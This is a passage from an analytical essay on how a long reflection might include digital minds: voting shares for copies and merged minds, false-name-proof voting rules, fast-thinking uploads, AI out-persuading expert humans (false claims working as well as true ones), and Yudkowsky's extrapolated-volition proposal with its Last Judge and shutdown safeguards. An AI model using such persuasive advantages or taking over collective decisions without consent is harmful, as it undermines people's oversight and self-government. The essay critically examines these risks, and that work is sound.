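Taking away the votes of minds that merge would only encourage them to merge everything except the little they needed to stay legally separate. Under vote-sharing, if Shriya-2, who has half a vote, merges with her partner Alaleh, who has a whole one, the resulting mind might have a vote and a half, and it could go on absorbing other minds until it had a million votes. But if every merged mind had just one vote, Alaleh would lose influence whenever she merged with a voter who had a whole vote, since the pair would have one vote instead of two. One vote per lineage would work worst, because a merged mind belongs to two lineages, and after enough mergers every mind would belong to all of them.

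The similarity discount works best here, since officials would compare minds as they are now and ignore their origins. The thousand copies' combined weight would fall towards a single vote each night and rise a little during the day. But somebody would have to inspect every voter's mind continually, which few people would accept from any government.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances might have some collective rights and responsibilities, such as a shared reputation. This would suit a group that wanted to act as one party, but it would do little to help a member who wanted to leave, particularly if the others could outvote her.

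### Voting rules that ignore extra voters

Since identifying copies is so difficult, it would be convenient to have a voting rule under which extra copies made no difference. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer studied a similar problem in 2008. In an anonymous online poll, one person can vote many times under false names. Conitzer calls a rule anonymity-proof if it meets two conditions:

- participation: nobody ever gets a better result by staying away than by voting;
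- false-name-proofness: nobody ever gets a better result by casting additional votes.

Like May, he also required neutrality.

With two options, it is easy to see how much these conditions rule out. Let *f(a, b)* be the chance that option *x* wins when *a* people vote for it and *b* vote for *y*. By participation, one more supporter of *x* can't reduce that chance. By false-name-proofness, one more vote for *x* can't increase it if *x* already has a supporter, because that supporter might have cast the extra vote herself. So for every *a* of at least 1,

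$$f(a+1,b)=f(a,b).$$

The same reasoning applies to *y*. Once each side has at least one vote, no further vote can change either side's chance of winning, and neutrality makes that chance exactly one half. The votes can therefore affect the result only when everybody agrees. If eight billion people vote for *x* and one person votes for *y*, the outcome must still be a coin toss.

Conitzer proved that with more than two options, even the most responsive rule of this kind draws two options at random. If all voters prefer the same one of the two, it wins. Otherwise the winner is chosen by coin flip. Suppose everyone on Earth ranks three options in the same order. The favourite is in two of the three possible pairs, so it wins only two times in three. With ten options, it would win only one time in five, which makes the rule a poor way to choose an irreversible future.

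The result assumes that extra votes are free. Conitzer and Liad Wagman found that if each extra vote costs the voter something, a rule for two options can resist false names and still almost always choose the majority's favourite when there are many voters. The rule chooses the majority's favourite much less reliably if it must also resist groups that share the cost of extra votes. A family of copies with the same aims and a common bank account would be such a group. Making each copy expensive would therefore help somewhat against a lone copier with little money, but not much against Robo-Elon.

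Organisers who want votes to affect the result therefore need a way to identify or limit copies. The two cases also differ morally, because the extra identities in Conitzer's polls are fictional and ignoring them wrongs nobody.

### A copy with a life of her own

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe Emma, an imaginary digital mind that a company builds by combining thousands of people's brain scans. She thinks much as an adult human does. The company sells her labour, makes copies of her and deletes many of them. She has no right to vote, own property or make contracts, and the company keeps her from developing political views in case they annoy its customers. Bradley and Saad count her disenfranchisement as one of ten ways the company wrongs her, because a rational agent with her abilities has a significant interest in helping shape the rules she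 lives under.

Twenty years after the copying, Shriya-2 has brought up a child and made her own friends, and she would lose her home if the verdict went against digital minds. The law binds her as much as it binds Shriya-1, so under the all-subjected principle she has the same claim to a say. It would be strange to deny her a vote because somebody very like her had already voted. Schwitzgebel observes that if she has no vote, she isn't fully her sister's equal.

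A rule that copies can never vote is meant to stop people from manufacturing voters, but it would also encourage employers to create workers who could do a citizen's job without being able to vote for better conditions. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself, in response to demand from employers, until it formed a huge exploited underclass.

The day after the copying, Shriya-1's vote already represents Shriya-2 almost completely, and giving Shriya-2 a whole vote would reward copying. Twenty years later, leaving her with half a vote is much more unfair, and giving her a whole one does little for anyone who hoped to gain by copying. So copies could start by sharing the original's vote and later become eligible for their own, provided that whole votes didn't become available as fast as people could make copies.

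Organisers could limit the number of new votes as well as the number of new minds. For example, each year they could issue new votes for copies equal to 1% of the electorate and give them by lot to copies that had lived apart for at least seven years, with no more than one a year for any lineage. An electorate of eight billion would gain 80 million votes in the first year and, if nothing else changed, would double in about 70 years. Digital minds could still become a majority eventually, but by then humans would have lived alongside them for most of a lifetime. Disguised copies and merged minds would remain a problem, since officials would still have to decide who belonged to which lineage.

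An assembly would need no such quota for hearing copies, since it can consider an argument once, however many of them make it. But if one copy reports that her employer is mistreating her, the others can't report it for her, so the assembly should listen to her separately.

Many copies might still wait decades for a whole vote while bound by decisions in which they had only a tiny share. They would have a complaint that nobody would have if the copies were never made, which is a reason to restrict copying too, even where it doesn't threaten an election.

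## Participants who think faster or better than others

Limits on copying would stop anyone from creating extra votes, but a mind with a single vote could still have far more influence than the rest. Suppose the retired judge's upload runs 1,000 times faster than her brain did. During a 30-day consultation on a draft verdict, she would live through about 82 years. She may reason no better than before, only faster. Another participant might think at human speed but see through arguments that baffle everyone else. A third might be ordinary in both respects but able to persuade almost anyone.

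### What speed buys

Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to computing speed, so a mind has the same experience whether its computation takes an hour or a second. For the judge, five minutes of a human's speech last three and a half days. If a human opponent spends a day studying her proposal, she has 2.7 subjective years to prepare for his reply.

Much of her power would come from drafting. If she wrote 500 words per hour of her own time without a break, she would produce 12 million words a day, and a person who reads for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need 100 days to read them. People who think at human speed would mostly comment on her drafts. She could also have the last word, because an amendment she began one minute before the deadline could contain almost 17 hours of work, and no human would have time to read it.

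She could do even more if she controlled the agenda. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three plans. One group prefers A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and the last prefers C to A to B. Two-thirds majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If the first vote is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. Whoever sets the order and knows how people rank the plans can therefore choose the winner, even though everyone has exactly one vote. Human organisers would rarely have time to learn the rankings, but the judge has 82 years to work them out from what people have published.

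But she can't hurry other people's answers. If she asks a farmer how he feels about her draft and he talks for ten minutes, hearing him out takes a week of her own time.

### Calendar time or subjective time

Schwitzgebel also considers slow minds. An AI person who wanted many children might save money by running them at a tenth or a hundredth of human speed, and he asks whether they would then deserve a tenth or a hundredth of a vote each. The best argument for weighting votes by speed is that a mind's stake in a rule depends partly on how much time it experiences under that rule. Ten years of an unjust law would be 10,000 years for the judge, so by this argument she should have 1,000 votes.

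Giving each participant one vote, whatever their speed, is better than weighting votes by speed. Under weighting, a digital mind that rented chips a thousand times faster would gain as many votes as it would by making 999 copies of itself. Weighting would also work like a property qualification, because a mind that could afford only a hundredth of human speed would have a hundredth of a vote, although it might badly need the protection. Schwitzgebel also mentions minds that can pause or change speed at will, and such a mind could run slowly all year and very fast on polling day.

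A fair deadline has to allow for the subjective time of slower minds, because a mind that runs at a hundredth of human speed experiences a 30-day consultation as about seven hours. Waiting periods that protect other people should follow the calendar instead. If subjective years counted, a copy of the judge who had to wait seven years before voting would qualify in less than three days. Speaking time should depend on the audience, because an hour-long speech takes an hour of a human listener's time no matter who gives it.

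Fast minds could reasonably complain about having to wait. A month's delay that humans hardly notice would feel like 82 years to the judge. She could slow down or pause, but she would lose years she might have spent with friends who run at her speed. If digital minds had no rights in the meantime, they could experience a thousand years of mistreatment for each extra year that humans spent reflecting.

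### Learning and becoming

How long humans need depends on their task. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a scenario in which the country leading in AI invites representatives of every country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world after human-level AI. If they need longer, they can adopt temporary rules for a year and then renegotiate. The whole process might take thousands of years if human decision-makers want to do all the reflecting themselves, or only months if they are willing to defer to AI advisers. MacAskill also thinks the process could be short in calendar time.

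Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, argues that such estimates confuse learning with becoming. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs, and AI systems can speed it up enormously by producing evidence and arguments in parallel. Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides, which Torges thinks takes engagement, experience and practice on the timescale of a human life.

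One of Torges's examples is a person who wants revenge. An AI system simulates her many times and reports that if she became a more whole person, she would see that revenge gets in the way of a good life. She may believe the report and still want revenge, because to lose the desire she has to live through whatever would change her. Different simulations might also give different answers, depending on the kind of reflection they assume, and Torges denies that any one kind has special authority. She can't escape the problem by handing the decision to an AI system, because she would still have to choose between a system that follows her present wishes and one that follows the wishes she might come to have.

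Torges thinks this remains a problem even if there are moral facts, because someone can learn such a fact and not be moved by it. If the truth seemed abhorrent at first, people would have to want to overcome their reaction, and they might not.

The argument about how a forecast can affect a person's values is convincing, but people sometimes act on values they don't yet have. A student who is bored by opera may take a course in it because friends who know her well expect her to come to love it. In the same way, a civilization could act on conclusions that most of its members knew but had not internalized. That might be enough if the aim were to find the right answer and the AI systems were reliable, but it would be a poor substitute if the aim were the consensus Ord describes, which people would still accept in a thousand years.

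Torges's limit also applies less to uploads than to biological humans. The judge could live a whole human life in a month, at least among other fast minds, and finish the consultation with values she would not have recognised when it began. The human participants, only a month older, would have to decide whether she had grown wiser or her values had merely drifted, and they would not have time to go through the same experiences to find out.

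A one-month convention would combine the values fast minds reached after reflection with the values everyone else arrived with. If fast minds held a majority, they could end the discussion before humans had begun to change their values. Forethought's plan would be safer if participants who think at human speed could vote among themselves to extend the convention, and if temporary rules protected digital minds in the meantime.

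### More votes for better judgement

Giving slower participants more time would not help those who could never follow the argument. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving a vote to nearly every adult who could read, write and do simple arithmetic, and extra votes to people of better judgement. He rejected wealth as the test and preferred occupations, degrees and examinations that anyone could take. In an 1859 pamphlet, he had suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a doctor or lawyer. But he insisted that the educated must never have enough votes to overrule everyone else.

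The philosopher Jason Brennan makes the best-known modern case for "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He thinks ignorant voters wrong the people who have to live with their choices, much as jurors would wrong a defendant if they ignored the evidence and convicted on a whim. The options he discusses include extra votes for people who pass a test of political knowledge, and a council of experts that could veto laws but not make them.

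A result from 1982 by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush shows how many extra votes accuracy would justify. Under the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, the most accurate rule gives a voter who is right with probability *p* the weight

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A human who is right 55% of the time gets a weight of 0.2. A mind that is right 99% of the time gets 4.6, as much as 23 such humans, and one that is wrong once in 10,000 questions gets 9.2, as much as 46. If eight billion people voted and their errors were independent, even a nearly infallible mind would have almost no effect on the result.

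But if the correlation between people's errors were 0.1, the rough formula for copies would count all of humanity as about ten independent opinions, with a total weight of 2. The mind that is right 99% of the time would outweigh all of them combined. So the argument from accuracy depends on how much people's moral mistakes are correlated, and nobody can measure that without already knowing the right answers.

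### Whether the wise may rule

David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), grants that political questions may have correct answers and that some people may know more of them than others, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but she has no right to perform it against his will. Estlund holds that any justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every qualified (roughly, every reasonable) point of view. He also holds that reasonable people will always disagree about who the wise are. For example, graduates may know more economics than others but share prejudices, including some that nobody has identified, that cancel the benefit.

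American history gives such suspicions some support. *Human Enhancements and Voting* (Blodgett-Ford, 2021) describes how Southern states used literacy tests, among other devices, to keep Black citizens from voting for about a century after the Constitution enfranchised them. Some states exempted anyone descended from a man who could vote before 1867, which spared illiterate white voters.

Estlund was writing about differences among humans, and part of his objection weakens when the gap in ability is much larger. No reasonable person disputes that the best chess programs play better than any human. If an AI system had been right about every testable question for thirty years, it would be hard to doubt its competence. Torges expects people to defer to AI systems about facts for this reason. But a verdict about values has no test that everyone accepts, and a wider gap makes errors harder to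 catch, just as a student who can find some of her professor's mistakes can't find any in a proof far beyond her.

In the example of the doctor, the patient may refuse the operation even if he is sure that she is right, and a better doctor would have no more right to operate on him. Parents do have authority over small children, who are far less capable, without asking for their consent. But parents are supposed to raise a child who will no longer need them, and courts can intervene if they are cruel. Humans ruled by a far more capable mind might never outgrow its rule and would have no one to appeal to.

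Estlund allows an exception for cases where refusing to obey would be wrong. After a plane crash, for example, a flight attendant can order uninjured passengers to help the injured. A far abler mind could claim authority on the same grounds if it alone could prevent a disaster. That claim would be hard to rebut in an emergency, but a long reflection is supposed to begin once the emergencies are over.

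Brennan's comparison of voters with a jury raises a harder problem, because voters who reject good advice about factory farming or digital minds decide what happens to others, while a patient who refuses surgery risks only his own life. Estlund's objection explains why abler minds may not simply take over, but it doesn't show that a majority may do as it likes to beings without votes. Abler minds could reasonably have the power that proxies have to send such a decision back, but no extra votes.

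### Who gets believed

In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that deliberation favours people who already know how to argue in approved ways. Listeners take calm, general arguments more seriously than anger or personal stories, and they judge the same words differently depending on who says them. Giving everyone a turn to speak does not solve this. She suggested making more room for testimony, in which people describe their own situation in their own words without having to show that it serves a common good.

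Sanders relied partly on studies of juries. In the 1950s, Fred Strodtbeck and colleagues had people from real jury pools listen to recorded trials and reach verdicts. Men and people with high-status jobs talked more and had more influence. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) had 94 groups of five people decide how to redistribute money. When groups decided by majority, women who were outnumbered spoke for much less than an equal share of the time. The gap disappeared when groups had to be unanimous, even where there were few women, so the rules of a discussion can affect who speaks.

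Robert Luskin and colleagues found more reassuring evidence in 21 deliberative polls, in which randomly selected people discuss policy with balanced briefing papers and trained moderators. Across 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, the groups did not generally move towards the views of their more advantaged members. Sanders's warning therefore seems most relevant to discussions without such safeguards, although a study that measures only changes of opinion could miss unequal influence over which topics are discussed.

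AI systems could create a much larger inequality. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

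Some of the human persuaders had come top in an online persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table gives the results in points on the scale.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
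| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise for about eight hours against the AI that had beaten them. They showed no statistically clear improvement, and AI still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, persuaders asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity raised it by less than 7 pence.

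Much of AI's advantage came from speed. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly human lengths and delays, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the kinds of persuader, the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could hardly tell when a partner was giving them inaccurate information.

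The effects had also faded when measured again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to a level too small for the researchers to detect. This fits Torges's view that being told something seldom changes a person for long, although an opinion about a British policy is much shallower than a value. The fading is a strong reason to leave many months between the last campaign and the vote when the verdict is irreversible.

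Unlike in a deliberation, each participant in the experiments heard one stranger argue one side. Opponents who could reply would probably reduce the effect, but they would need to keep up with a speaker who can make 37 claims in 15 minutes.

### What would make the exchange more equal

Moving at the pace of the slowest participant would stop the judge from submitting amendments that nobody has time to read. Organisers could freeze the text for two months before a vote and draw the order of votes by lot, which would remove her control over the agenda. However, if the pace followed the slowest mind, anyone could stall the process by running a digital mind at a thousandth of human speed, since giving it the equivalent of 30 days would take 82 years. A better rule would be to set the pace for ordinary humans and pay for enough computing to bring slower digital minds up to it.

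Equal speaking budgets would deal more directly with persuasion. Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of speech may need adapting for AI systems with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws restrict what billionaires can do. The experiment with slowed-down AI suggests that a limit on words would remove much of the advantage. It would not make everyone equal, because the slowed-down AI still matched coached debaters, who moved people about twice as far as ordinary people did. A budget could also keep out true and important information. Organisers could reduce that risk by limiting only what reaches everyone and letting any participant add to a searchable archive.

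Budgets wouldn't help people who can't follow the arguments. Optional enhancement, such as a brain implant that improved memory, might help some of them. But once most people have an enhancement, it soon stops being optional. Blodgett-Ford warns that if enhancement became the norm, people without it might come to be seen as disabled and lose the right to vote. As a working hypothesis, she proposes that enhanced and unenhanced people should both vote directly, and she thinks both must help design the rules. That would keep someone who refused an implant for religious reasons from being excluded, but enhanced people could still out-argue them.

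Giving everyone an equally good AI assistant would be less intrusive. The assistant could help a farmer put his complaint in terms that an assembly would take seriously. That would answer part of Sanders's objection, although the farmer would not need to change his style if the assembly listened to testimony. Assistants might help listeners even more. People in the experiments had no help in checking 37 claims, and an assistant could check them all before the next message arrived.

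Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if all users had equal access, the companies supplying the systems would still have power because they could decide which positions their models argue for. Several independent suppliers, and public tests of whether an assistant argues equally well for opposing views, would reduce this danger. People would also have to resist letting the assistant decide for them. The more information it had about someone, the more tempting it would be to skip the conversation and ask what she would conclude if she could reason as well as the assistant.

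## Predicting what people would want instead of asking them

If an AI system could work out what everyone would conclude after long reflection, a civilization might not need to hold the deliberation. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something close to this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what goal to give an AI system far more capable than any human. A person's extrapolated volition is what she would want if she knew more, thought better and had reflected longer. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it contains one. His volition is to have box B, where the diamond is.

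### How the extrapolation would work

The system would first model each living person's mind in as much detail as the prediction required. It would then improve the modelled minds, without changing the people themselves, to predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were, in Yudkowsky's words, "more the people we wished we were". Ideally, the prediction would match the opinions you would hold after gaining new knowledge, thinking for a year and growing up for another fifty.

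The third of these improvements is the least familiar. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. A model of Fred with less hatred predicts that he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

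Next, the models would interact, because people form their views in company. Finally, the system would compare the results and act only where they agreed. Yudkowsky would give less weight to a wish if it was hard to predict, if it contradicted the person's other wishes, or if her present self would find it hard to understand. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, and it would take more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it.

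A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives a simple example. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips by an AI system but disagree about pizza toppings. A system following extrapolated volition should then protect people from the paperclip-maker and let them choose their own toppings. If people's extrapolated wishes had nothing in common, Yudkowsky wanted the system to stop safely rather than force an answer.

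He intended the system to govern temporarily. It could replace its own rules with whatever people's extrapolated wishes favoured, and direct voting would take over as people's decisions came closer to their volitions. In a revision to the same essay, he doubted whether the thresholds for agreement belonged in the starting rules, because a requirement to compromise could make bad rules almost impossible to replace.

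### The case for replacing participation

Extrapolating what people would want would take none of their time. Giving everyone alive one minute to speak would take thousands of years, but models of those people could exchange arguments in their place.

Predicting what people would want would also make ordinary lobbying useless. A billionaire could not sway the models with advertisements, and a fast-thinking mind could not overwhelm them with last-minute amendments. However, lobbyists could target the people who designed the system. Specifying what the models should predict people would want if they "knew more" is not neutral, because someone has to decide, for example, whether that includes knowing that there is a god or that there isn't.

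Another attraction is that the procedure would include people who cannot speak for themselves. Arbital proposes extrapolating the wishes of very young children and of uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI. These people do not vote in elections, and a proxy can only guess at what they would say.

People who disagree about values might also agree on the procedure before they know its result. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but accept the same experiment. Yudkowsky asked himself what he would advise terrorists who were building such a system and sincerely wanted to avoid moral mistakes. He would tell them to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity instead of relying on their present beliefs, so he thought he should do the same.

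### Whose wishes to extrapolate

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the system extrapolates. Yudkowsky limits it to living humans. The system could still admit others later, for example if humans who reflected for long enough decided that animals deserve a say. Arbital argues that people's extrapolated wishes will favour including mammals if that is right, and that building it in from the start would make the mistake hard to undo if it is wrong. It adds that an extrapolated animal might want very strange things, such as to rule over other animals that suffer.

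Arbital also argues that animals cannot withdraw their support from the project. This applies the rule of including those who could break the agreement, which is a poor guide to who ought to take part. The rule would also justify giving the powerful extra weight if the aim is to avoid conflict, which Arbital opposes. A reader comments on the page that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who could obstruct the project.

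The humans-only base therefore relies on human concern for others. According to Arbital, this should be enough for animals, because few people would gain much by hurting them in a rich future, and a small number of strong objectors could prevent it. But the outcome depends on how much people gain. Suppose that the strengths of people's wishes add up, and that out of every 100 people, 95 would each gain 1 unit from a practice that harms digital minds, while the other 5 oppose it with a strength of 20 each. The objectors win by 100 to 95. If the gain rises to 2 units each and the digital minds suffer just as much as before, the objectors lose by 190 to 100.

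Arbital addresses this danger with a hypothetical case in which 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would allow the enslavement of artificial beings as long as they themselves were among the owners. Its remedy is to extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors and let them accept or reject the result. If they reject it, the system tries again without the parts of people's reasoning that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. If they reject that too, the system shuts down. This might prevent the worst outcomes, but it gives a veto to a small, unelected group, and the artificial beings would still depend on others caring about them.

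Adrià Moret thinks it is too risky to extrapolate only humans' wishes and trust that they would come to care about other sentient beings. His paper *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes "Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which would include every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient. He compares the human-only approach to a system that extrapolates only men's wishes. Men who reflected for long enough might come to care about women's interests as much as their own, but they might not, so nobody would accept such a system on that basis. Moret thinks humans are even less likely to give enough weight to the interests of animals and digital minds, and he cites factory farming as evidence. The harm from being wrong could also be enormous if a civilization filled other planets with suffering wildlife or ran vast numbers of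 suffering digital minds.

Moret would add future beings to the base only once they existed. If the system tried to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted, it could succeed by creating huge numbers of minds with very simple wishes. Under Moret's rule, those already in the base decide which minds to create, knowing that the new minds will join them. This removes the system's incentive to create minds that are easy to satisfy, though a united majority could still create minds that share the majority's views.

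Moret responds to the worry that predators would want violent things by arguing that their victims' wish not to suffer would be stronger and that there would be far more victims than predators. But if numbers count in this way, insects could also outweigh humanity on questions that have little to do with suffering.

### Creatures with no view of their own improvement

A deeper objection to Moret's proposal is that animals may have nothing to extrapolate. Fred hopes to become less hateful, which gives the system a direction for improving his model, but a hen has no opinion about what kind of hen she should become. If designers gave a model of her the ability to reason about justice, its conclusions might reflect only their choices.

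Moret answers that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either, and that the improvements would supply the missing abilities in both cases. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the two cases differ in who chooses the direction of the improvements. Yudkowsky himself insists that the system has to start from each person's own idea of wisdom.

But the objection applies equally to babies. Yudkowsky observes that the idea that infants should grow into human adults comes from their genes and parents, and isn't in a six-month-old's mind. A system that extrapolated only what was in that mind might turn a baby into a very clever being that never became a person. He would let the extrapolated wishes of the wider population decide how infants should develop. If a six-month-old can belong to the base on those terms, a hen can't be excluded for lacking a view of its own improvement.

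Some improvements still make sense for the hen. If she is about to eat poisoned grain, we can reasonably say she would avoid it if she knew what it would do to her. She also wants to escape pain, and that wish can be counted as it is, without philosophical development. So the system could count animals' wishes to avoid suffering without guessing what a hen would think about settling space. This would give Moret much of the protection he wants, and proxies for animals would not have to go beyond the evidence.

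Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to build his version. A system that valued digital minds but misread their suffering might create enormous numbers of them by mistake, and people who wanted a humans-only base might react in ways that left animals worse off.

### Prediction without consent

Suppose the system predicts that Fred would abandon his religion after fifty years of reflection, and it reorganises his society accordingly. Fred has heard the arguments and still disagrees. Yudkowsky thinks Fred's disagreement should be decisive between humans. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He applies different rules to an AI system, partly because he thinks humans extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives.

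Better predictions would not remove the problem. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that political legitimacy requires informed consent, which people can't give to a process they don't understand. A voter can see that her ballot counts once, but she can't see how a complex AI system has weighed a model of her against eight billion others.

Yudkowsky replies that the result would have no moral authority and that nobody would have to change their opinions to fit it. He thinks of it as emergency first aid for humanity, perhaps limited to a few background rules. Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would agree, but once she wakes up they have to ask her, however sure they are of her answer. His reply therefore works for a catastrophe that leaves no time for a vote, but not for a long reflection, when people can answer for themselves.

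He also says the system would shut itself down if people's extrapolated wishes were against using it. This is a useful safeguard, but it still relies on predicting whether people would consent instead of asking them.

### What taking part does to people

A woman who wants a dam built may change her mind after spending a week with a family whose village it would flood, and she may listen differently in later arguments about other things. A model of her as she was before the visit could easily miss both changes, and Torges would add that telling her the model's conclusion would not change her in the same way.

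Yudkowsky can reply that his models are supposed to grow up together, so a good enough model would spend that week with a model of the family. But he acknowledges that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be a person. In that case, the system would create billions of digital minds, put them through decades of argument and then switch them off. If designers made sure that the models were not sentient, the predictions might be less accurate. Yudkowsky worries that they could even be biased on particular questions, such as which models count as sentient.

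He hopes that a population will be easier to predict than a person. The system might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would support a proposal, without knowing which people. That is plausible when errors about individuals cancel out. They would not cancel out if the models underestimated everyone's capacity to be moved by strangers, because all the errors would then be in the same direction.

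### The order of improvements

The result may also depend on the order of the improvements, even if the system starts with the same person and adds the same facts. Suppose Fred wants to be less hateful and doesn't yet know that Steve attacked his sister. If the system first makes its model of Fred less hateful and then adds knowledge of the attack, it may predict that Fred would want Steve to stand trial. If it adds that knowledge first, it may predict that Fred would stop wanting to be less hateful and might end up wanting Steve dead.

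Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different results, each endorsing the procedure that produced it. He would let the designers try making the improvements in a second order if the first produced no agreement, but he warns against trying many, because designers who ran sixteen versions and picked the one they liked would be gerrymandering. He suggests a limit of three attempts, which would give the designers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3).

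That limits how far the designers can cheat, but it doesn't show that the first order to produce agreement is the right one. A more cautious rule would run several orders and act only on what all of them supported. In Fred's case, the system would have no instruction about Steve's punishment, though both versions might want to protect his sister. The rule would leave many questions unanswered, which is acceptable if living people can then discuss them.

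### Checking and contesting the answer

A person who loses a vote can demand a recount, but it is much less clear how she could challenge a system that predicts she would have agreed with it after fifty years of reflection. Revel and Pénigaud point out that people couldn't verify that the system had treated everyone's contributions equally, and that nobody could be held responsible if it hadn't.

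Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This limit is meant to stop the judge from redesigning the future to suit himself. Arbital suggests going as far as putting the judge, who would be a volunteer, in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that no other information gets out.

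A good future might look terrible to the judge. Yudkowsky imagines showing the United States of 2000 to Americans in 1800, many of whom would have been appalled by interracial marriage. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks might reject a future because it contained no glorious deaths in battle. A horrified judge can't tell whether the mistake is the system's or his own. If he could hear the system's reasons, he could at least assess them. Yet Yudkowsky guesses that a system which argued with people or displayed its reasoning would harm them, because they would stop working things out for themselves. Someone who shares Lafont's view that people owe a justification to those they coerce will find it unacceptable to withhold the reasons.

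His better reply is that nobody should trust such a system until they have seen it work. Organisers could test it on questions whose answers will soon be known. For example, they could have it predict what each of 1,000 people will think after a month of deliberation, seal the predictions, and compare them with what those people actually think afterwards. A long record of success would be good evidence that the system can predict changes that take a month, but much weaker evidence that it can predict changes that take fifty years.

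### How well language models predict people

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used interviews with 1,052 people to build language-model agents that imitated them. The agents then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that the agents matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 out of 100 answers, an agent with that relative accuracy gets 68 right.

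This result was impressive, but the agents were predicting what people already thought, which is much easier than predicting what they would think after learning more. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) later compared people with "digital twins", language models that imitate them using detailed information about each person. The twins tended to be more accurate for people who had more education, higher incomes or moderate political views, and for those who attended religious services moderately often. A verdict based on such twins would be most likely to misrepresent the views of poor people and people with unusual convictions, who already struggle to be heard in ordinary politics.

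Collecting more information about each person may not be enough to predict what that person wants. The full title of *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) says that richer personas "fail to deliver individual fidelity". An item mean is the average answer to a survey question, and a model whose predictions stay close to that average can seem better at predicting individuals than it is. If 70% of people support a policy, a model that predicts that everyone supports it will be right about 70% of people but wrong about every opponent.

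The most relevant question for extrapolation is whether models can predict how people change their minds. A 2026 paper by Sebastian Pohl and colleagues, cited in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), is titled *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (LLMs are large language models). Yudkowsky had in mind a far more capable system, perhaps with a complete readout of each person's brain, so these results don't show that his idea is impossible, but they are a good reason not to let present simulations replace anyone's vote.

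### Whether there is a collective will to predict

Even perfect predictions of individuals might not reveal what humanity wants. Revel and Pénigaud argue that the collective will is indeterminate, because it doesn't exist independently of the procedures that people use to find it. They give an example with seven voters and three options:

- four prefer A to B to C;
- two prefer B to C to A;
- one prefers C to B to A.

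If the option with the most first choices wins, A wins with four. If each voter gives 2 points to her first choice and 1 to her second, B wins by 9 points to 8. The group's choice therefore depends on the voting rule, even though everyone's preferences are known.

People's preferences also depend on the circumstances in which they express them. Someone may vote one way in secret and another way in public, and it isn't obvious which vote shows what she really wants. If deliberation partly creates people's preferences, there may be no complete set to discover beforehand.

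Yudkowsky reasonably replies that his system would act only where there was a clear answer about what humanity would want. If humanity wanted nothing in particular on a question, the system should leave it alone. But designers would still have to decide how much agreement was enough and how to compare a weak wish with a strong one, and those decisions would determine the result in close cases.

Indeterminacy is also a problem for people who reject extrapolation. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, define the will of humanity as the set of every human's own considered judgements about possible futures. This leaves people to form their own judgements, but Konya and colleagues admit that combining these into a single decision still requires a rule, and they don't say which rule is right. The advantage of asking people is that they can argue about the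 rule, see how it affects them and demand another.

### Predictions that propose, people who ratify

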